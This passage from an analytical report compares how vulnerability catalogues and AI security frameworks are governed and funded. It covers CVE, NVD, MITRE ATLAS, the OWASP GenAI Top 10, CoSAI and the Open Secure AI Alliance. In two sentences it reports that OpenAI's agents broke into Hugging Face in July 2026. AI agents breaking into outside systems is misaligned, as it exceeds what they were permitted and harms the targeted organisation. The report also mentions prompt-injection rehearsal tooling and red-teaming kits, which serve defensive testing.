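The paper sets no targets or deadlines for any of these measures. Ronald Lewis of the software security company Black Duck asked in IT Pro's *How CISA plans to shake up the CVE program* what error rate CISA would accept, how quickly CNAs should respond and how complete a good record has to be. Some measures are also hard to interpret without a target. A high correction rate could mean that CNAs publish careless records or that they maintain their records well.

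*CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) includes comments from other critics. Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, pointed out that the programme could already calculate many of these measures but doesn't publish them. Tom Alrich, who leads an OWASP working group on software identifiers, said the plan ignores the most important problem, which is that a large and growing share of new records have no machine-readable identifier for the affected software. Without one, a company's tools can't match a record against the list of software the company runs, so a person has to do it.

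According to CISA, 79.9% of the CNAs that had published a record in the six months before August 2025 included a severity score and the type of weakness, up 9.4 percentage points in a year. This looks encouraging, but it is a share of CNAs, not of records. A vendor with three records a year counts as much as one with three thousand, so the figure doesn't measure how likely the next record is to be complete.

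Some of the missing definitions may come from users. In April 2025 the CVE Board (2025) discussed a working group for people who rely on CVE data, because several members thought these users' views were underrepresented. That group, the CVE Consumer Working Group, is now drafting its *CVE Data Quality Assessment Framework*, which starts from the tasks practitioners do with CVE records, identifies how the information for each task can fail, and defines a measure that a computer can calculate for each failure.

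### The backlog at the National Vulnerability Database

A CVE record often contains little more than a number, a description and some links. A second public service, NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), adds information to these records. An article on Energy Central lists the three main additions as a severity score, identifiers for the affected products and the type of weakness. Many commercial scanners depend on this work, which is called enrichment.

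In February 2024 NIST sharply cut back enrichment, and it has never cleared the backlog that built up. In April 2025 it put off work on records from before 2018, and a year later it stopped trying to enrich every record. *NIST Revamps Vulnerability Database Prioritization to Manage CVE Surge* (Jamison, 2026) describes the new policy, under which NIST prioritizes flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in software that a 2021 executive order defines as critical. NIST still lists other flaws but marks them "Not Scheduled", and it moved the backlog from before 1 March 2026 into the same category. It also no longer routinely adds its own severity score when a record already has one.

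Some such policy is hard to avoid, because submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, and at that rate it could handle fewer than half of the 96,000 forecast for 2026. Its priorities follow from who funds it. If a clinic in Portugal uses a specialised booking system that no US agency has bought and that isn't on the critical list, NIST will probably not enrich the record of a flaw in that system until someone has exploited the flaw. A national government can pay for a global public good, but when money is short it will tend to protect its own systems first.

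Public funding has worked less well for the NVD than for CVE. Both depend on federal money and faced the same rise in volume, but CVE could add CNAs to share the work, while NIST did most of the NVD's enrichment itself. In January 2024, before the backlog appeared, the CVE Board (2024) asked its secretariat to check on plans for an industry consortium on the NVD, so NIST had already considered getting help from companies. Two programmes are too few to prove much, but they suggest that a public steward copes with growth better when it distributes the work. Distributing it also makes quality uneven, as the arguments over CVE records show.

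### The attempt to write CVE into law

CISA sponsors CVE, but no statute requires it to. In 2026 two Democratic members of the House of Representatives, Delia Ramirez and George Whitesides, proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill to change this. Tod Beardsley, a CVE Board member who used to work at CISA, analysed the text for the security company runZero (2026). The amendment would place the programme under CISA by law and keep any money from Congress available until it is spent, rather than letting it expire at the end of a budget year. CISA could also accept voluntary contributions from abroad.

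A new board of at most 15 members would set policy. CISA, NIST and the top-level Roots would have permanent seats. CISA's director would appoint the other members, initially including at least five from the existing board, and could remove members only for specific causes, such as neglect of duty.

Beardsley liked the idea of a board with the authority to make the operator raise its data standards. He worried that other countries would build their own systems if CVE became an explicit arm of the US government, though he noted that they cooperate readily with NASA. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who oversees CISA's work on CVE, told a conference in August 2026 that recognition in law would help but that detailed rules could make the programme less flexible. Her example was a pilot scheme that would let selected AI companies assign CVE numbers to flaws their own models find. The programme may need to bring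 AI experts into its leadership, and narrow rules on board membership could make that harder.

The amendment never got a vote. According to Beardsley, the House Rules Committee cleared it for debate on 29 June, but the next day the House rejected the terms of debate for the whole bill. Government Executive reported in August that the committee had not selected the amendment for the floor. The two accounts are consistent if the committee drew up a new list after the June defeat. The Record's *Extension of CISA 2015 info-sharing protections passes* reports that the House approved the bill by 216 votes to 212. When Beardsley wrote, the Senate's version did not mention CVE. The proposal could still enter the 2027 bill only if the negotiators who merge the two versions added it.

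### Rival ways to run the catalogue

In April 2025, before CISA announced the extension, several members of the CVE Board launched the CVE Foundation. They had spent a year planning to move CVE to a non-profit funded by governments, companies and charities. They argue, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to continue backing CVE Program after April funding fiasco* (2025), that no single country makes or uses all the world's software, so none should own the catalogue. The proposal keeps most of the public-good case but removes the dependence on one sponsor, which failed in 2025. CISA's objection about the influence of large funders still applies, and a foundation would have to raise new funding every few years. The foundation has been rethinking its plans since CVE's funding improved, and Allor questioned the need to fight for control of a program he could already use.

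*CVE at a Crossroads*, a paper from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, proposes a similar change with a larger role for governments. It would separate the numbering of flaws from everything else. Several governments, philanthropies and industry would fund a Global Vulnerability Catalog, which would take over CVE's records and assign identifiers. Each country or region would then run its own services on top, such as advice on which flaws to fix first. The Portuguese clinic could then turn to a European service for what NIST no longer provides. Governments would have to agree on how to split the cost, and any of them could free ride.

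The European Union already has something close to one of these regional services. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, launched the European Vulnerability Database in May 2025. The database relies on CVE identifiers, and ENISA presents it as a complement to CVE. ENISA has also gained influence within the CVE programme. It became a CNA in 2024 and a Root in November 2025, and it now wants to become a top-level Root alongside CISA and MITRE. About a fifth of all CNAs are European. A split is still possible, however. CSO Online reports early discussions about amending the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, to refer to an identifier that ENISA manages.

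GCVE departs furthest from the present model. CIRCL, the Luxembourg centre that also hosts the ATLAS techniques for MISP, launched it in April 2025. Each participating organisation receives its own authority number and then issues identifiers under its own rules without asking a central body for permission, so the end of one contract couldn't stop the system. Old CVE entries carry over under authority number 0. For example, CVE-2021-44228, a flaw in a Java logging tool, is also GCVE-0-2021-44228.

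GCVE's weakness is that no central body can order an organisation to withdraw a duplicate number. If two organisations number the same flaw, users have to work out that the two entries match, which is the problem CVE was created to solve. Under CVE, when a CNA numbered flaws that other CNAs had already numbered in April 2025, it withdrew the duplicates promptly after its Root intervened. GCVE is most useful as a backup in case the CVE programme stops. It also depends on public money, because CIRCL is a government initiative.

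None of these proposals relies on the market alone. They differ mostly on how many governments should pay and how much control those governments should have.

### How MITRE runs ATLAS

MITRE operates both ATLAS and CVE, but ATLAS has a different mix of funding. MITRE's own staff maintain the catalogue, but much of its recent growth has come from Secure AI, a project that began in 2024 at MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense. The center is a research centre funded by member companies. Cunningham and Dotter, who describe the project from MITRE's side, credit it with helping to produce more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, over 10 mitigations and over 20 case studies. For comparison, the whole catalogue had 112 techniques and sub-techniques in September 2025.

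The project also paid for work that volunteers might not have done, such as the new submission forms, a filter that sorts techniques by maturity and help with the move to monthly releases. The team produced the first in a series of rapid reports on new AI incidents and wrote scripts that let an organisation rehearse a prompt injection attack on its own chatbot. MITRE has since made Secure AI an ongoing effort rather than a one-time one.

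ATLAS therefore only partly fits the publicly funded model, and it depends less on a single sponsor than CVE did in 2025. Secure AI would probably survive the loss of one or two of its sixteen contributors. But the contributors have their own priorities. Five are banks, at least four are security companies, and one is a health care provider. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among them. Some members also sell products that ATLAS entries may describe. MITRE's control over the final text is the main safeguard against their influence, much as it is in CVE disputes.

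ATLAS shares two of CVE's weaknesses. It depends on one operator, so trouble at MITRE could disrupt both catalogues. Its finances are also hard to judge, because Cunningham and Dotter give no figure for its core budget or staff. Without one, outsiders can't tell how much routine upkeep would continue if the companies left. The achievements Cunningham and Dotter list are mostly new entries and tools, not checks on old entries.

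Volume is a much smaller problem for ATLAS than for CVE. ATLAS entries are kinds of attack, so the catalogue grows by dozens of entries a year, compared with tens of thousands for CVE, and a small staff can review the additions. Nobody needs new ATLAS numbers urgently either. If MITRE stopped work on the catalogue, existing copies would remain useful for months.

The lack of urgency has a drawback, because a slow decline may not prompt a rescue. CVE's users noticed the threat to the programme within hours, and CISA acted the same day. The NVD declined over two years without a comparable rescue. If ATLAS ran short of money, it would probably decline slowly, as the NVD did, with fewer case studies and older advice.

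## The case for open volunteer communities

A volunteer community can start work without waiting for a contract. In the spring of 2023 Steve Wilson, then chief product officer of the security company Contrast Security, could find no comprehensive guide to the weaknesses of LLMs, so he drafted one alone over a weekend, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future*. Wilson writes in O'Reilly's *Chapter 2. The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* that he used ChatGPT to summarise research papers and then to draft a list in the format of OWASP's Top 10 for web applications. OWASP approved the project in May, and the volunteers who had joined Wilson published a first edition in August.

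Wilson and Scott Clinton now lead the OWASP GenAI Security Project, which grew out of that list. They argue that people who build and defend AI systems for a living see new attacks first. When the 2025 edition came out, OWASP (2024) quoted Wilson as crediting "professionals in the thick of today's LLM application security battles". The project tries to make it easy for them to help. Its *Project Governance* states that "Anyone with an interest in the project can join the community", and its *Becoming a Project Contributor* says a newcomer needs neither OWASP membership nor a signed agreement.

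The text is free, and its licence lets anyone copy and adapt it if they give credit and share the result on the same terms. If OWASP closed, another group could republish and maintain the list. Companies can sponsor the project, but the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Become A Sponsor* says that sponsorship "does not impact project governance, which remains open and unbiased".

OWASP's record supports part of this case. OWASP published its first Top 10 for web applications in 2003 and unveiled the eighth edition in 2025, according to its impact report (OWASP (2025)). Its mostly unpaid community has kept the list going for almost as long as the US government has paid for CVE.

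### How the GenAI project makes a Top 10

In April 2024 OWASP (2024) published a timetable for what became the 2025 edition.

| Stage | Planned dates in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Vote on the entries in the existing list | 15–30 April |
| Call for new entries | 15 May–15 June |
| Vote on entries | 16–30 June |
| Merge overlapping entries and shorten the list | 15 July–1 August |
| Analyse data and vote on the ranking | 1 August–1 September |
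| Edit the entries and lay out the document | 1–30 September |
| Publish | 1 October |

Contributors proposed entries by filling in a template and uploading it to a shared folder. They usually propose more than the list can hold. For the first edition, volunteers wrote up 43 candidate threats, according to OWASP. Each entry selected for the list has a lead, who revises it with suggestions from a public chat channel. The head of an initiative can also ask a board of outside experts to check the draft, but the rules don't require it.

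Most other decisions go through without a vote. A contributor posts a proposal, waits at least 72 hours and goes ahead if nobody objects, a method called lazy consensus. If discussion doesn't settle a matter, the project votes, but only initiative leads, the core team and the project's board have binding votes. The board and the core team elect the board's members, and the board can change the governance rules on its own. Anyone can contribute, but newcomers who disagree with the leadership can't vote it out. The OWASP Foundation, the project's parent, is more democratic. Its members elect seven directors for two-year terms, according to OWASP's *Global Board*.

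Nearly 500 experts joined the effort to write the first list, but only about 125 were active. By April 2025 the project had more than 600 contributing experts from more than 18 countries, according to IT Brew's *OWASP expands its LLM guidance beyond 'Top 10'* (2025). The core team for the 2025 edition has sixteen named members.

### Votes, incidents and vendors

To check its 2026 vote against evidence, the project collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms from AI. It used text classifiers to identify 6,639 with enough detail to use, ReversingLabs reports. The final ranking gives the practitioners' vote three-quarters of the weight and the incident data one-quarter, because the project's leaders didn't want one noisy year of data to overturn the judgement of hundreds of practitioners.

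The practitioner vote and the incident data sometimes produced very different rankings. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes the project's leaders as saying that such disagreements "taught us more than the agreements did". According to Infosecurity Magazine, prompt injection would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. Misinformation showed the widest gap, ranking near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident data, and it finished seventh.

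The published weights don't fully explain why prompt injection came first. Suppose the project had taken a weighted average of the two ranks, with the lowest score winning. Prompt injection ranked first in the vote and eleventh at best in the data, so it would have scored at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Invicti describes disclosure of sensitive information as the one entry on which the vote and the data fully agree. If both ranked it second, it would have scored 2 and beaten prompt injection. The project must therefore have combined the evidence in some other way. It may have used vote totals, in which prompt injection could have had a long lead, or made a further judgement at the end.

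OWASP explains the low incident count by saying that teams work hard to prevent prompt injection, so few clean exploits reach a public database. This may be true, but the same argument could be used to defend ranking any risk higher than its incident record supports. It would be more convincing if data showed that organisations with weak defences suffer many more injections than those with strong ones. Under-reporting also affects some risks more than others, since a company can fix an injection flaw quietly, while anyone who reads a chatbot's false answer can often see that it is wrong.

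OWASP relied far more on data for its 2021 web list, taking eight of the ten categories from test results and two from a survey of practitioners. The LLM project had no comparable data. Wilson told ReversingLabs that 2026 was the first time the project had enough data "for it to really weigh into the decision making".

A vote also gives influence to the voters' employers. Wilson now works for Exabeam, another security company. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM and GenAI* lists Michael Bargury as a workstream lead, and he co-founded Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. In OWASP's September 2026 announcement, Bargury said that the strong agreement on excessive agency, which had risen from sixth place to third, "tells enterprises where to start". The high rank suits Zenity's business, but the incident data also supports it, so it isn't evidence that anyone steered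 the result. Employer influence is harder to rule out for misinformation, which practitioners ranked far lower than the incident data did and for which fewer security companies sell a remedy. A breakdown of votes by employer would help show whether employers affected the ranking.

Sponsors get publicity, including their logo in everything the project produces, joint webinars and access to the project's media partners. Their money pays for running costs, outreach and specific work such as data gathering. The project has 140 sponsors, according to CyberRisk Alliance's speaker biography *Scott Clinton*, so it could probably lose any one of them without much harm. Companies can still gain influence by lending staff, whether or not they are sponsors, because an employee with time to attend weekly meetings can become an initiative lead with a binding vote.

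### How the AI Exchange feeds formal standards

Rob van der Veer of the Dutch company Software Improvement Group founded the AI Exchange, a separate OWASP project, to build one long guide to threats and controls. The project doesn't rank risks, and it offers its guide to the committees that write formal standards. Its *AI Exchange Charter* gives the aim as "NOT to set a standard, but to drive standards".

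Anyone can propose a change to the text of the OWASP AI Exchange on GitHub, a site for writing software and documents together. Regular contributors can apply to join a closed group of authors. Contributors must not promote commercial products, and they must disclose any connection to a tool or article they cite and label material use of AI in their submissions. These rules save reviewers some time and make a vendor's interest easier to spot. One contributor has already added an example from the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

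The text reaches the standards committees through liaisons. A liaison organisation can typically see a committee's drafts, send comments and propose wording, but it can't vote. In the summer of 2026, seventeen of the project's 83 listed contributors helped review the draft security standard for the EU AI Act. They included people from OpenAI, UBS and BNP Paribas. Most would have found it hard to join a national committee on their own.

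The Exchange's licence makes this easier because the project gives up its rights in the text. A standards body can copy a passage without permission or credit, even into a document that it sells. The GenAI project's licence requires credit and the same free terms for any adaptation, which wouldn't suit ISO's practice of selling standards. The drawback of wider use is that the Exchange's volunteers can correct their own guide at any time but can't correct a passage once a committee has adopted it.

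The OWASP AI Exchange claims that its 383 pages shaped both ISO/IEC 27090, ISO's standard on AI security, and the European draft. Outsiders can't easily check how much text the committees took, because committees generally share working drafts only with members and liaisons. The Exchange also lists helping to develop global guidelines and standards as a benefit of sponsorship. Anyone can already do this for free, so offering it to sponsors is odd and could give the impression that companies can buy access.

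### When volunteers run out of time

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, software that encrypts traffic for a large share of the world's websites. A computer using OpenSSL can check that a connection still works by sending a short message and stating its length, and the receiving computer sends the same message back. OpenSSL's developers forgot to make the program check the stated length. An attacker could send a few bytes, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever else was in that part of the server's memory, including passwords and secret keys. The faulty code had been public for two years when researchers disclosed the flaw in April 2014.

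Steve Marquess, who ran the foundation that raised money for OpenSSL, described its finances in a blog post that month, *Of Money, Responsibility, and Pride*. Donations came to about $2,000 a year, and total income, mostly from contract work, had never exceeded $1 million a year. One person worked on OpenSSL full time, and Marquess thought it needed at least six. Large companies offered money only after Heartbleed. Anyone could have read the code and found the mistake, but making the code open did not give people a reason to spend time checking it.

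The attack on xz Utils, a compression tool in most Linux systems, exploited a maintainer's exhaustion. Lasse Collin maintained the tool unpaid. From 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent in useful changes, and in 2022 other accounts, which were probably fake, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to accept help. Collin replied that xz was a hobby project and mentioned long-term mental health problems. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in early 2024 released two versions with a hidden backdoor, which would have let the attacker run commands on many servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor because logins to a machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. He disclosed it on 29 March 2024, before most stable versions of Linux had included it.

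A list of risks is a less attractive target, because nobody can take over a server by editing one. Harmful changes to it would also be easier to spot, because the list is in plain language, whereas Jia Tan hid the harmful code in test files that few people would read. But the GenAI project gives authority to people who contribute usefully over a long period, and Jia Tan gained Collin's trust in the same way. A patient contributor with a product to sell could weaken advice that competes with it, and busy reviewers might not notice.

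Overload is the more likely problem. The 2025 list was already behind schedule in September 2024, when OWASP's *V2 (2024) New Entry Submissions* (2024) named a lead for each entry. Ads Dawson led the whole list and was also responsible for three existing entries and one candidate. OWASP announced the list in mid-November, about six weeks late. A short delay does little harm to a yearly document, but the schedule depended heavily on one volunteer. Under the project's rules, every new proposal should also include a no-cost version, so work is unpaid by default.

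### The open letter and the loss of ZAP

In February 2023, more than 60 prominent OWASP members, many of them leaders of its best-known projects, sent an open letter to the foundation's board. One of them, Jeff Williams, who wrote the first Top 10, told Dark Reading that OWASP "simply isn't driving innovation anymore" (*Is OWASP at Risk of Irrelevance?*, 2023). The foundation had five staff and more than 270 projects. Some important projects were arranging their own sponsors, websites and tools.

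The signatories made five demands, recorded in the minutes of OWASP's *February 2023 Public Board / Leaders' Meeting* (2023). They wanted a funded community plan, a larger role in governance for companies and governments, better shared services, and active management of projects and local chapters. They also wanted money for paid developers and community managers, probably $5 million to $10 million a year for their own projects alone. Security Boulevard's *Is a Project Exodus From OWASP Looming?* (2023) reported that flagship projects had generated only $5,368 of income.

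Andrew van der Stock, OWASP's executive director, agreed with much of the letter and thought that full-time staff would produce better work faster. But he doubted that members would accept a board like the one at the Linux Foundation's Open Source Security Foundation, where companies buy seats through their membership. More company money might therefore have reduced OWASP's independence. Chenxi Wang, a former board member, also warned that funding a few priority projects could put newer ones at a disadvantage.

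ZAP, a free tool that scans websites for security flaws, was among the projects whose leaders signed. Hundreds of thousands of companies and individuals used it, but most of its small core team worked on it in their own time, according to ZAP (2023). In August 2023 its founder announced that ZAP would leave OWASP for a new project at the Linux Foundation. The founder credited OWASP with bringing the tool many users but said that it had struggled to invest in big projects (ZAP, 2023). For the first time, two people could work on ZAP full time.

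The funding promised under the new arrangement fell through within months, and by March 2024 ZAP was close to shutting down, according to ZAP (2024). The security company Crash Override then agreed to pay two maintainers to spend 80% of their time on ZAP for two years. ZAP's founder had hoped that companies which benefited from the tool would donate enough to let it grow. Some smaller companies had helped, but most of the larger ones that used ZAP in commercial services had never paid or had stopped paying. Checkmarx, which sells security testing software, now employs three core team members, although the team still controls the project.

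This is free riding much as Olson described it, and it continued after ZAP left OWASP. ZAP is especially hard to sustain because a scanner needs constant engineering and competes with commercial products that have hundreds of staff. A text framework takes much less work to maintain, but it would need some of the same upkeep if it grew to include working tools and test data.

### What OWASP has tried since

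OWASP first replied in March 2023, saying that it had reformed project funding and spent twice as much on projects as on chapters in 2022. Security Boulevard found the reply short on detail. Later that month Mark Curphey, OWASP's founder and one of two board members who had signed the letter, asked each colleague what would have to change for the foundation to respond. Curphey then resigned, according to the minutes of OWASP's *March 2023 Videoconference* (2023).

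The foundation has made more progress on coordination than on funding. Its 2025 slides, which list Starr Brown under projects and grants, describe the kind of improvements the letter had asked for (OWASP). OWASP raised the number of accounts projects could use on one software-sharing service from five to fifty, and began combining their cloud accounts and archiving code last updated in 2023 or earlier. These changes save volunteers some administrative work but don't provide pay for maintainers.

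Some projects have sought money themselves. In April 2023 the leaders of SAMM, OWASP's model for judging how well a company builds secure software, asked the board for $800,000 over four years to add to their team of volunteers (OWASP, *April 2023 Agenda/Minutes*, 2023). The GenAI project launched a sponsorship programme in 2024. The programme's success may owe a lot to current interest in AI, so less fashionable projects can't count on the same income. In March 2026 board members were still discussing how OWASP's strategy should treat funding, and Steve Springett pointed to the Linux Foundation, which had put funding first in a recent announcement (OWASP, *Draft Strategy Document*, 2026).

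OWASP has done more to guard against vendors' influence. Its *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024) binds everyone who takes part in its activities, including unpaid contributors. The GenAI project has also disclosed how much its vote counts toward the ranking, which lets outsiders question the result. The conflict policy is harder to assess, because it works only if people disclose their interests and step back from decisions that affect their employers. Because so many experts in the field work for vendors, strict enforcement could leave some entries with few qualified reviewers.

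Having several maintainers per project helps with illness and overwork, but only if they check each other's changes, because a maintainer may be malicious. The second maintainer of xz was the attacker. The AI Exchange has a leadership team of three and publishes most contributors' names, often with their employers. These details make an invented contributor easier to spot, but they don't prove that anyone is who they claim to be. Under the GenAI project's rules, if an initiative's lead leaves and nobody replaces them, the board decides whether to retire the initiative, so users may at least learn that an abandoned guide is out of date.

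## The case for consortia funded by companies

ZAP's team could not get most of the companies that profited from the tool to pay for it. A consortium tries to fix this by asking companies for regular dues and staff time and giving them a say in the result. Its supporters argue that the firms building AI systems know the most about how those systems fail. A company with millions of chatbot users can see which attacks people try, which ones succeed and how much a fix annoys ordinary users. Its engineers can work on a framework as part of their jobs. It also has something to gain, because customers worried about prompt injection may put off buying any company's AI product.

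Companies are wary of adopting a framework that a competitor owns and can change. Consortia address this concern by giving the framework to a neutral legal host. The host applies the same rules to every member, and contributors license their work to everyone, so no company can take its part back. Open procedures also lower the antitrust risk that competitors run when they meet to agree on technical rules.

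### How the Coalition for Secure AI works

Google worked for about a year to assemble CoSAI, as Adkins and Venables explain in *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* (2024). The coalition started in July 2024 with fourteen members, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. Its legal host is OASIS Open, a non-profit that publishes standards and supports open source projects. Companies join as sponsors, at the rates listed in CoSAI's *Join Us*.

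| Sponsor | Annual dues |
|---|---|
| Premier | $70,000 |
| General, 2,000 or more employees | $31,500 |
| General, 500–1,999 employees | $19,000 |
| General, 100–499 employees | $12,500 |
| General, 10–99 employees | $6,300 |
| General, fewer than 10 employees | $2,600 |
| Non-profit trade associations, academic bodies, local government and some national agencies | $1,300 |

Each sponsor has one vote on the governing board, so a start-up that pays $2,600 has the same vote as Google. The board sets the strategy and budget, approves official publications and decides which of them to submit to OASIS's standards process or to bodies such as ISO. According to OASIS Open's *Join an Open Project*, premier sponsors' one financial privilege is that they can direct up to $20,000 of their dues to an extra service or activity of their choice, if the board agrees.

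CoSAI's technical steering committee oversees the work and has one seat on the board. It includes academic, non-profit and government members as well as sponsors. Four workstreams write drafts on the AI supply chain, preparing defenders, risk governance and the secure design of AI agents. Anyone can contribute for free after signing a licence agreement, and people from outside the sponsoring organisations can become maintainers, who review proposed changes.

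The dues can't pay for much of this work. CoSAI's *Meta Joins Coalition for Secure AI as Premier Sponsor* (February 2026) named ten Premier sponsors among more than 40 partners. At list price, those ten pay a total of $700,000 a year. If thirty others all paid the highest general rate, they would add $945,000. CoSAI's income from dues is therefore probably below $1.7 million a year, and it has to cover administration, legal services, events and publicity. The drafting depends on engineers whose employers lend their time, so a sponsor would do more damage by withdrawing its engineers than by withdrawing its dues.

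The charter of CoSAI (2024) puts documents and data under a licence that requires only credit, and code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which also gives users rights to any patents that contributors hold on their contributions. Unlike the licence on OWASP's list, these permissive licences let a vendor put the material into a paid product and keep its improvements private. This makes the material easier for companies to adopt, but they may never share some of the best corrections.

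The coalition has been productive. CoSAI (2026) lists six main publications between September 2025 and May 2026, including guides to signing AI models, responding to AI incidents and managing the identities of AI agents. All six are guidance, so their publication is not evidence that anyone has adopted them.

### What happens after a company gives a framework away

Google published its Secure AI Framework (SAIF) in 2023. When the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) started a year later, its charter described SAIF as separate and let Google decide whether to contribute any of it. Google contributed SAIF data in September 2025. According to OASIS Open's *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025), the contribution included a map of AI security risks, now called the CoSAI Risk Map, which the coalition promised to keep updating. Google can still develop SAIF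 by itself, in which case the two texts could diverge.

A group within CoSAI now works on the map, but there is little public evidence of how many people outside Google have changed it. According to CoSAI, the map's GitHub repository had 92 stars (bookmarks) and 35 forks (copies made to change or build on the original) in July 2026. The repository for CoSAI's administrative documents had 90 stars, so the stars probably reflect interest in the coalition more than use of the map. A better measure would be the number of changes accepted since the donation, grouped by the contributor's employer.

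Cisco's Project CodeGuard moved faster. Cisco released it as open source in October 2025 and donated it to CoSAI in February 2026. CodeGuard is a set of plain-text security rules for AI coding assistants. One rule tells the assistant not to put passwords in the code. Some rules always apply, and the assistant looks up others when it needs them, for example when it works on encryption. A translator converts the rules into the format each assistant reads. OASIS Open's *Cisco Donates Project CodeGuard to Coalition for Secure AI* (2026) says a special interest group will do further work on the project.

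Since CodeGuard was already free to use, the donation mainly changed who decides what goes into it. Santos (2026) argues in *Cisco's Donation of Project CodeGuard to CoSAI* that shared control will keep the rules neutral between coding platforms and attract more experts. Cisco promised that its own engineers would continue to contribute. When it announced the donation, it also predicted that Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Microsoft would contribute.

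Both donors still have a lot of influence. The governing board's two co-chairs are David LaBianca of Google and Omar Santos of Cisco, and Santos announced his own employer's gift on CoSAI's behalf. This is not improper, since the largest contributors often end up leading. But a rival that distrusted Cisco's control of CodeGuard would have some reason to wait and see whether the rules change when Cisco disagrees.

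An older framework, SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), is the best evidence that a donated framework can outgrow its donor. It helps users check that a program came from the source code and build process its maker claims. The service that builds the program records how it did so, and the user's software checks that record. The first of three levels requires only that the record exist. The second requires a hosted build service to sign it, and the third requires that service to be hard to tamper with.

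Google based SLSA on a check it had used internally for years. It published the framework in 2021 with the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a consortium within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host for open source projects. Contributors from several companies released version 1.0 in 2023. The same year GitHub, owned by Google's competitor Microsoft, began to support SLSA records for npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages. A competitor's use of the framework in working infrastructure is much better evidence of adoption than a list of members. CoSAI's supply chain workstream now aims to extend SLSA records to AI models, so that users can check who trained a model and whether anyone has altered it since.

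SLSA has an advantage over the Risk Map because it requires little work from each project. One build service can produce the records for thousands of projects, and software can check them, whereas somebody has to read a risk map and decide how it applies. CodeGuard is closer to SLSA in this respect, because a coding assistant can apply its rules without the programmer studying them.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

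NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips that run AI models, launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) counts roughly two dozen founding members, while Linuxiac's *NVIDIA and Linux Foundation Form Open Secure AI Alliance* counts more than 40. The founding members included Microsoft, Cisco, IBM and Hugging Face. A week later the alliance had more than 120 members, including Intel, Visa and BlackRock.

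Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had still not joined the Open Secure AI Alliance in October, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026), although all four belong to CoSAI. The Alliance's purpose may be part of the reason. Its *AI security has to be built in the open* calls open models "foundational to secure AI". NVIDIA can sell chips to anyone who runs an open model, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their money from closed models. This can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI, Google and Meta have released open models too. When Tech.eu asked why OpenAI was absent, Mark Weatherford, NVIDIA's head of cybersecurity policy, replied that several big companies had not signed up and that hundreds of others were waiting for approval.

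NVIDIA gave up formal control of the Open Secure AI Alliance on 2 September, five weeks after the launch, when the group moved to the Linux Foundation. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, found it "a little troubling" that a single company largely directed the group. According to Virtualization Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026), the foundation had been a partner from the start, tasked with giving competitors a neutral place to work together. The move should make it easier for NVIDIA's rivals to contribute, though NVIDIA's engineers may still do much of the work.

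The Alliance has announced much more than its members have produced together. In August they presented a long list of free tools, and SiliconANGLE described the companies as handing over code. Several of these tools existed before the Alliance did. Microsoft published PyRIT, a kit for simulating attacks on AI systems, in 2024, and Amazon released Cedar, a language for writing access rules, in 2023. @IT's *「AIエージェントはモデルだけじゃない」 NVIDIAらが説く“エージェント防御”の勘所と共有の仕組み* lists CodeGuard among the tools from Alliance members, but Cisco had given it to CoSAI six months earlier. GitLab's *Building AI security in the open* (2026), which announces that the company has joined, describes its participation as extending work already under way.

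A shared collection can help defenders find and combine tools. But the number of tools is a poor measure of what the Alliance has added, and two consortia can list the same project as an achievement. The Alliance's first joint text was a draft for comment on SAFE, a proposed confidential exchange for reports of AI incidents. In early September, the Alliance's website listed no other drafts for comment and no finished framework.

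### Money after Heartbleed and Log4Shell

Companies have been quick to promise money after a crisis. In April 2014, within weeks of Heartbleed, the Linux Foundation set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative. About a dozen companies, including Google, Microsoft and Facebook, each pledged $100,000 a year for at least three years. The initiative paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers, though Steve Marquess thought the project needed six. It also supported the software that synchronizes computers' clocks and OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers.

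This was a real improvement, but it reached only a small part of the software that companies depend on. OpenSSF took over the initiative's work in 2020. In December 2021, researchers disclosed Log4Shell (CVE-2021-44228), a flaw in the Java logging tool Log4j. An attacker could run commands on a server by getting it to log a certain line of text. Log4j was in a vast number of products, and its maintainers were mostly volunteers, as OpenSSL's had been seven years earlier.

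OpenSSF and the Linux Foundation published *The Open Source Software Security Mobilization Plan* in May 2022. It called for about $150 million over two years for ten kinds of work, including training, code audits and emergency help for maintainers. Amazon, Ericsson, Google, Intel, Microsoft and VMware pledged just over $30 million, about a fifth of the total.

It is harder to establish how much the six companies paid, because there seems to be no public account comparing payments with pledges, and a company may count its own engineers' time or an existing project towards what it promised. Grants from Alpha-Omega, a related project that Google and Microsoft started in early 2022 with $5 million, are easier to trace. It has paid for security staff at the foundations behind the Python and Rust programming languages. The Linux Foundation later announced $12.5 million in grants for open source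 security, and GitHub named Alpha-Omega as the project it supports in its statement on the announcement. These sums are useful but far below $150 million.

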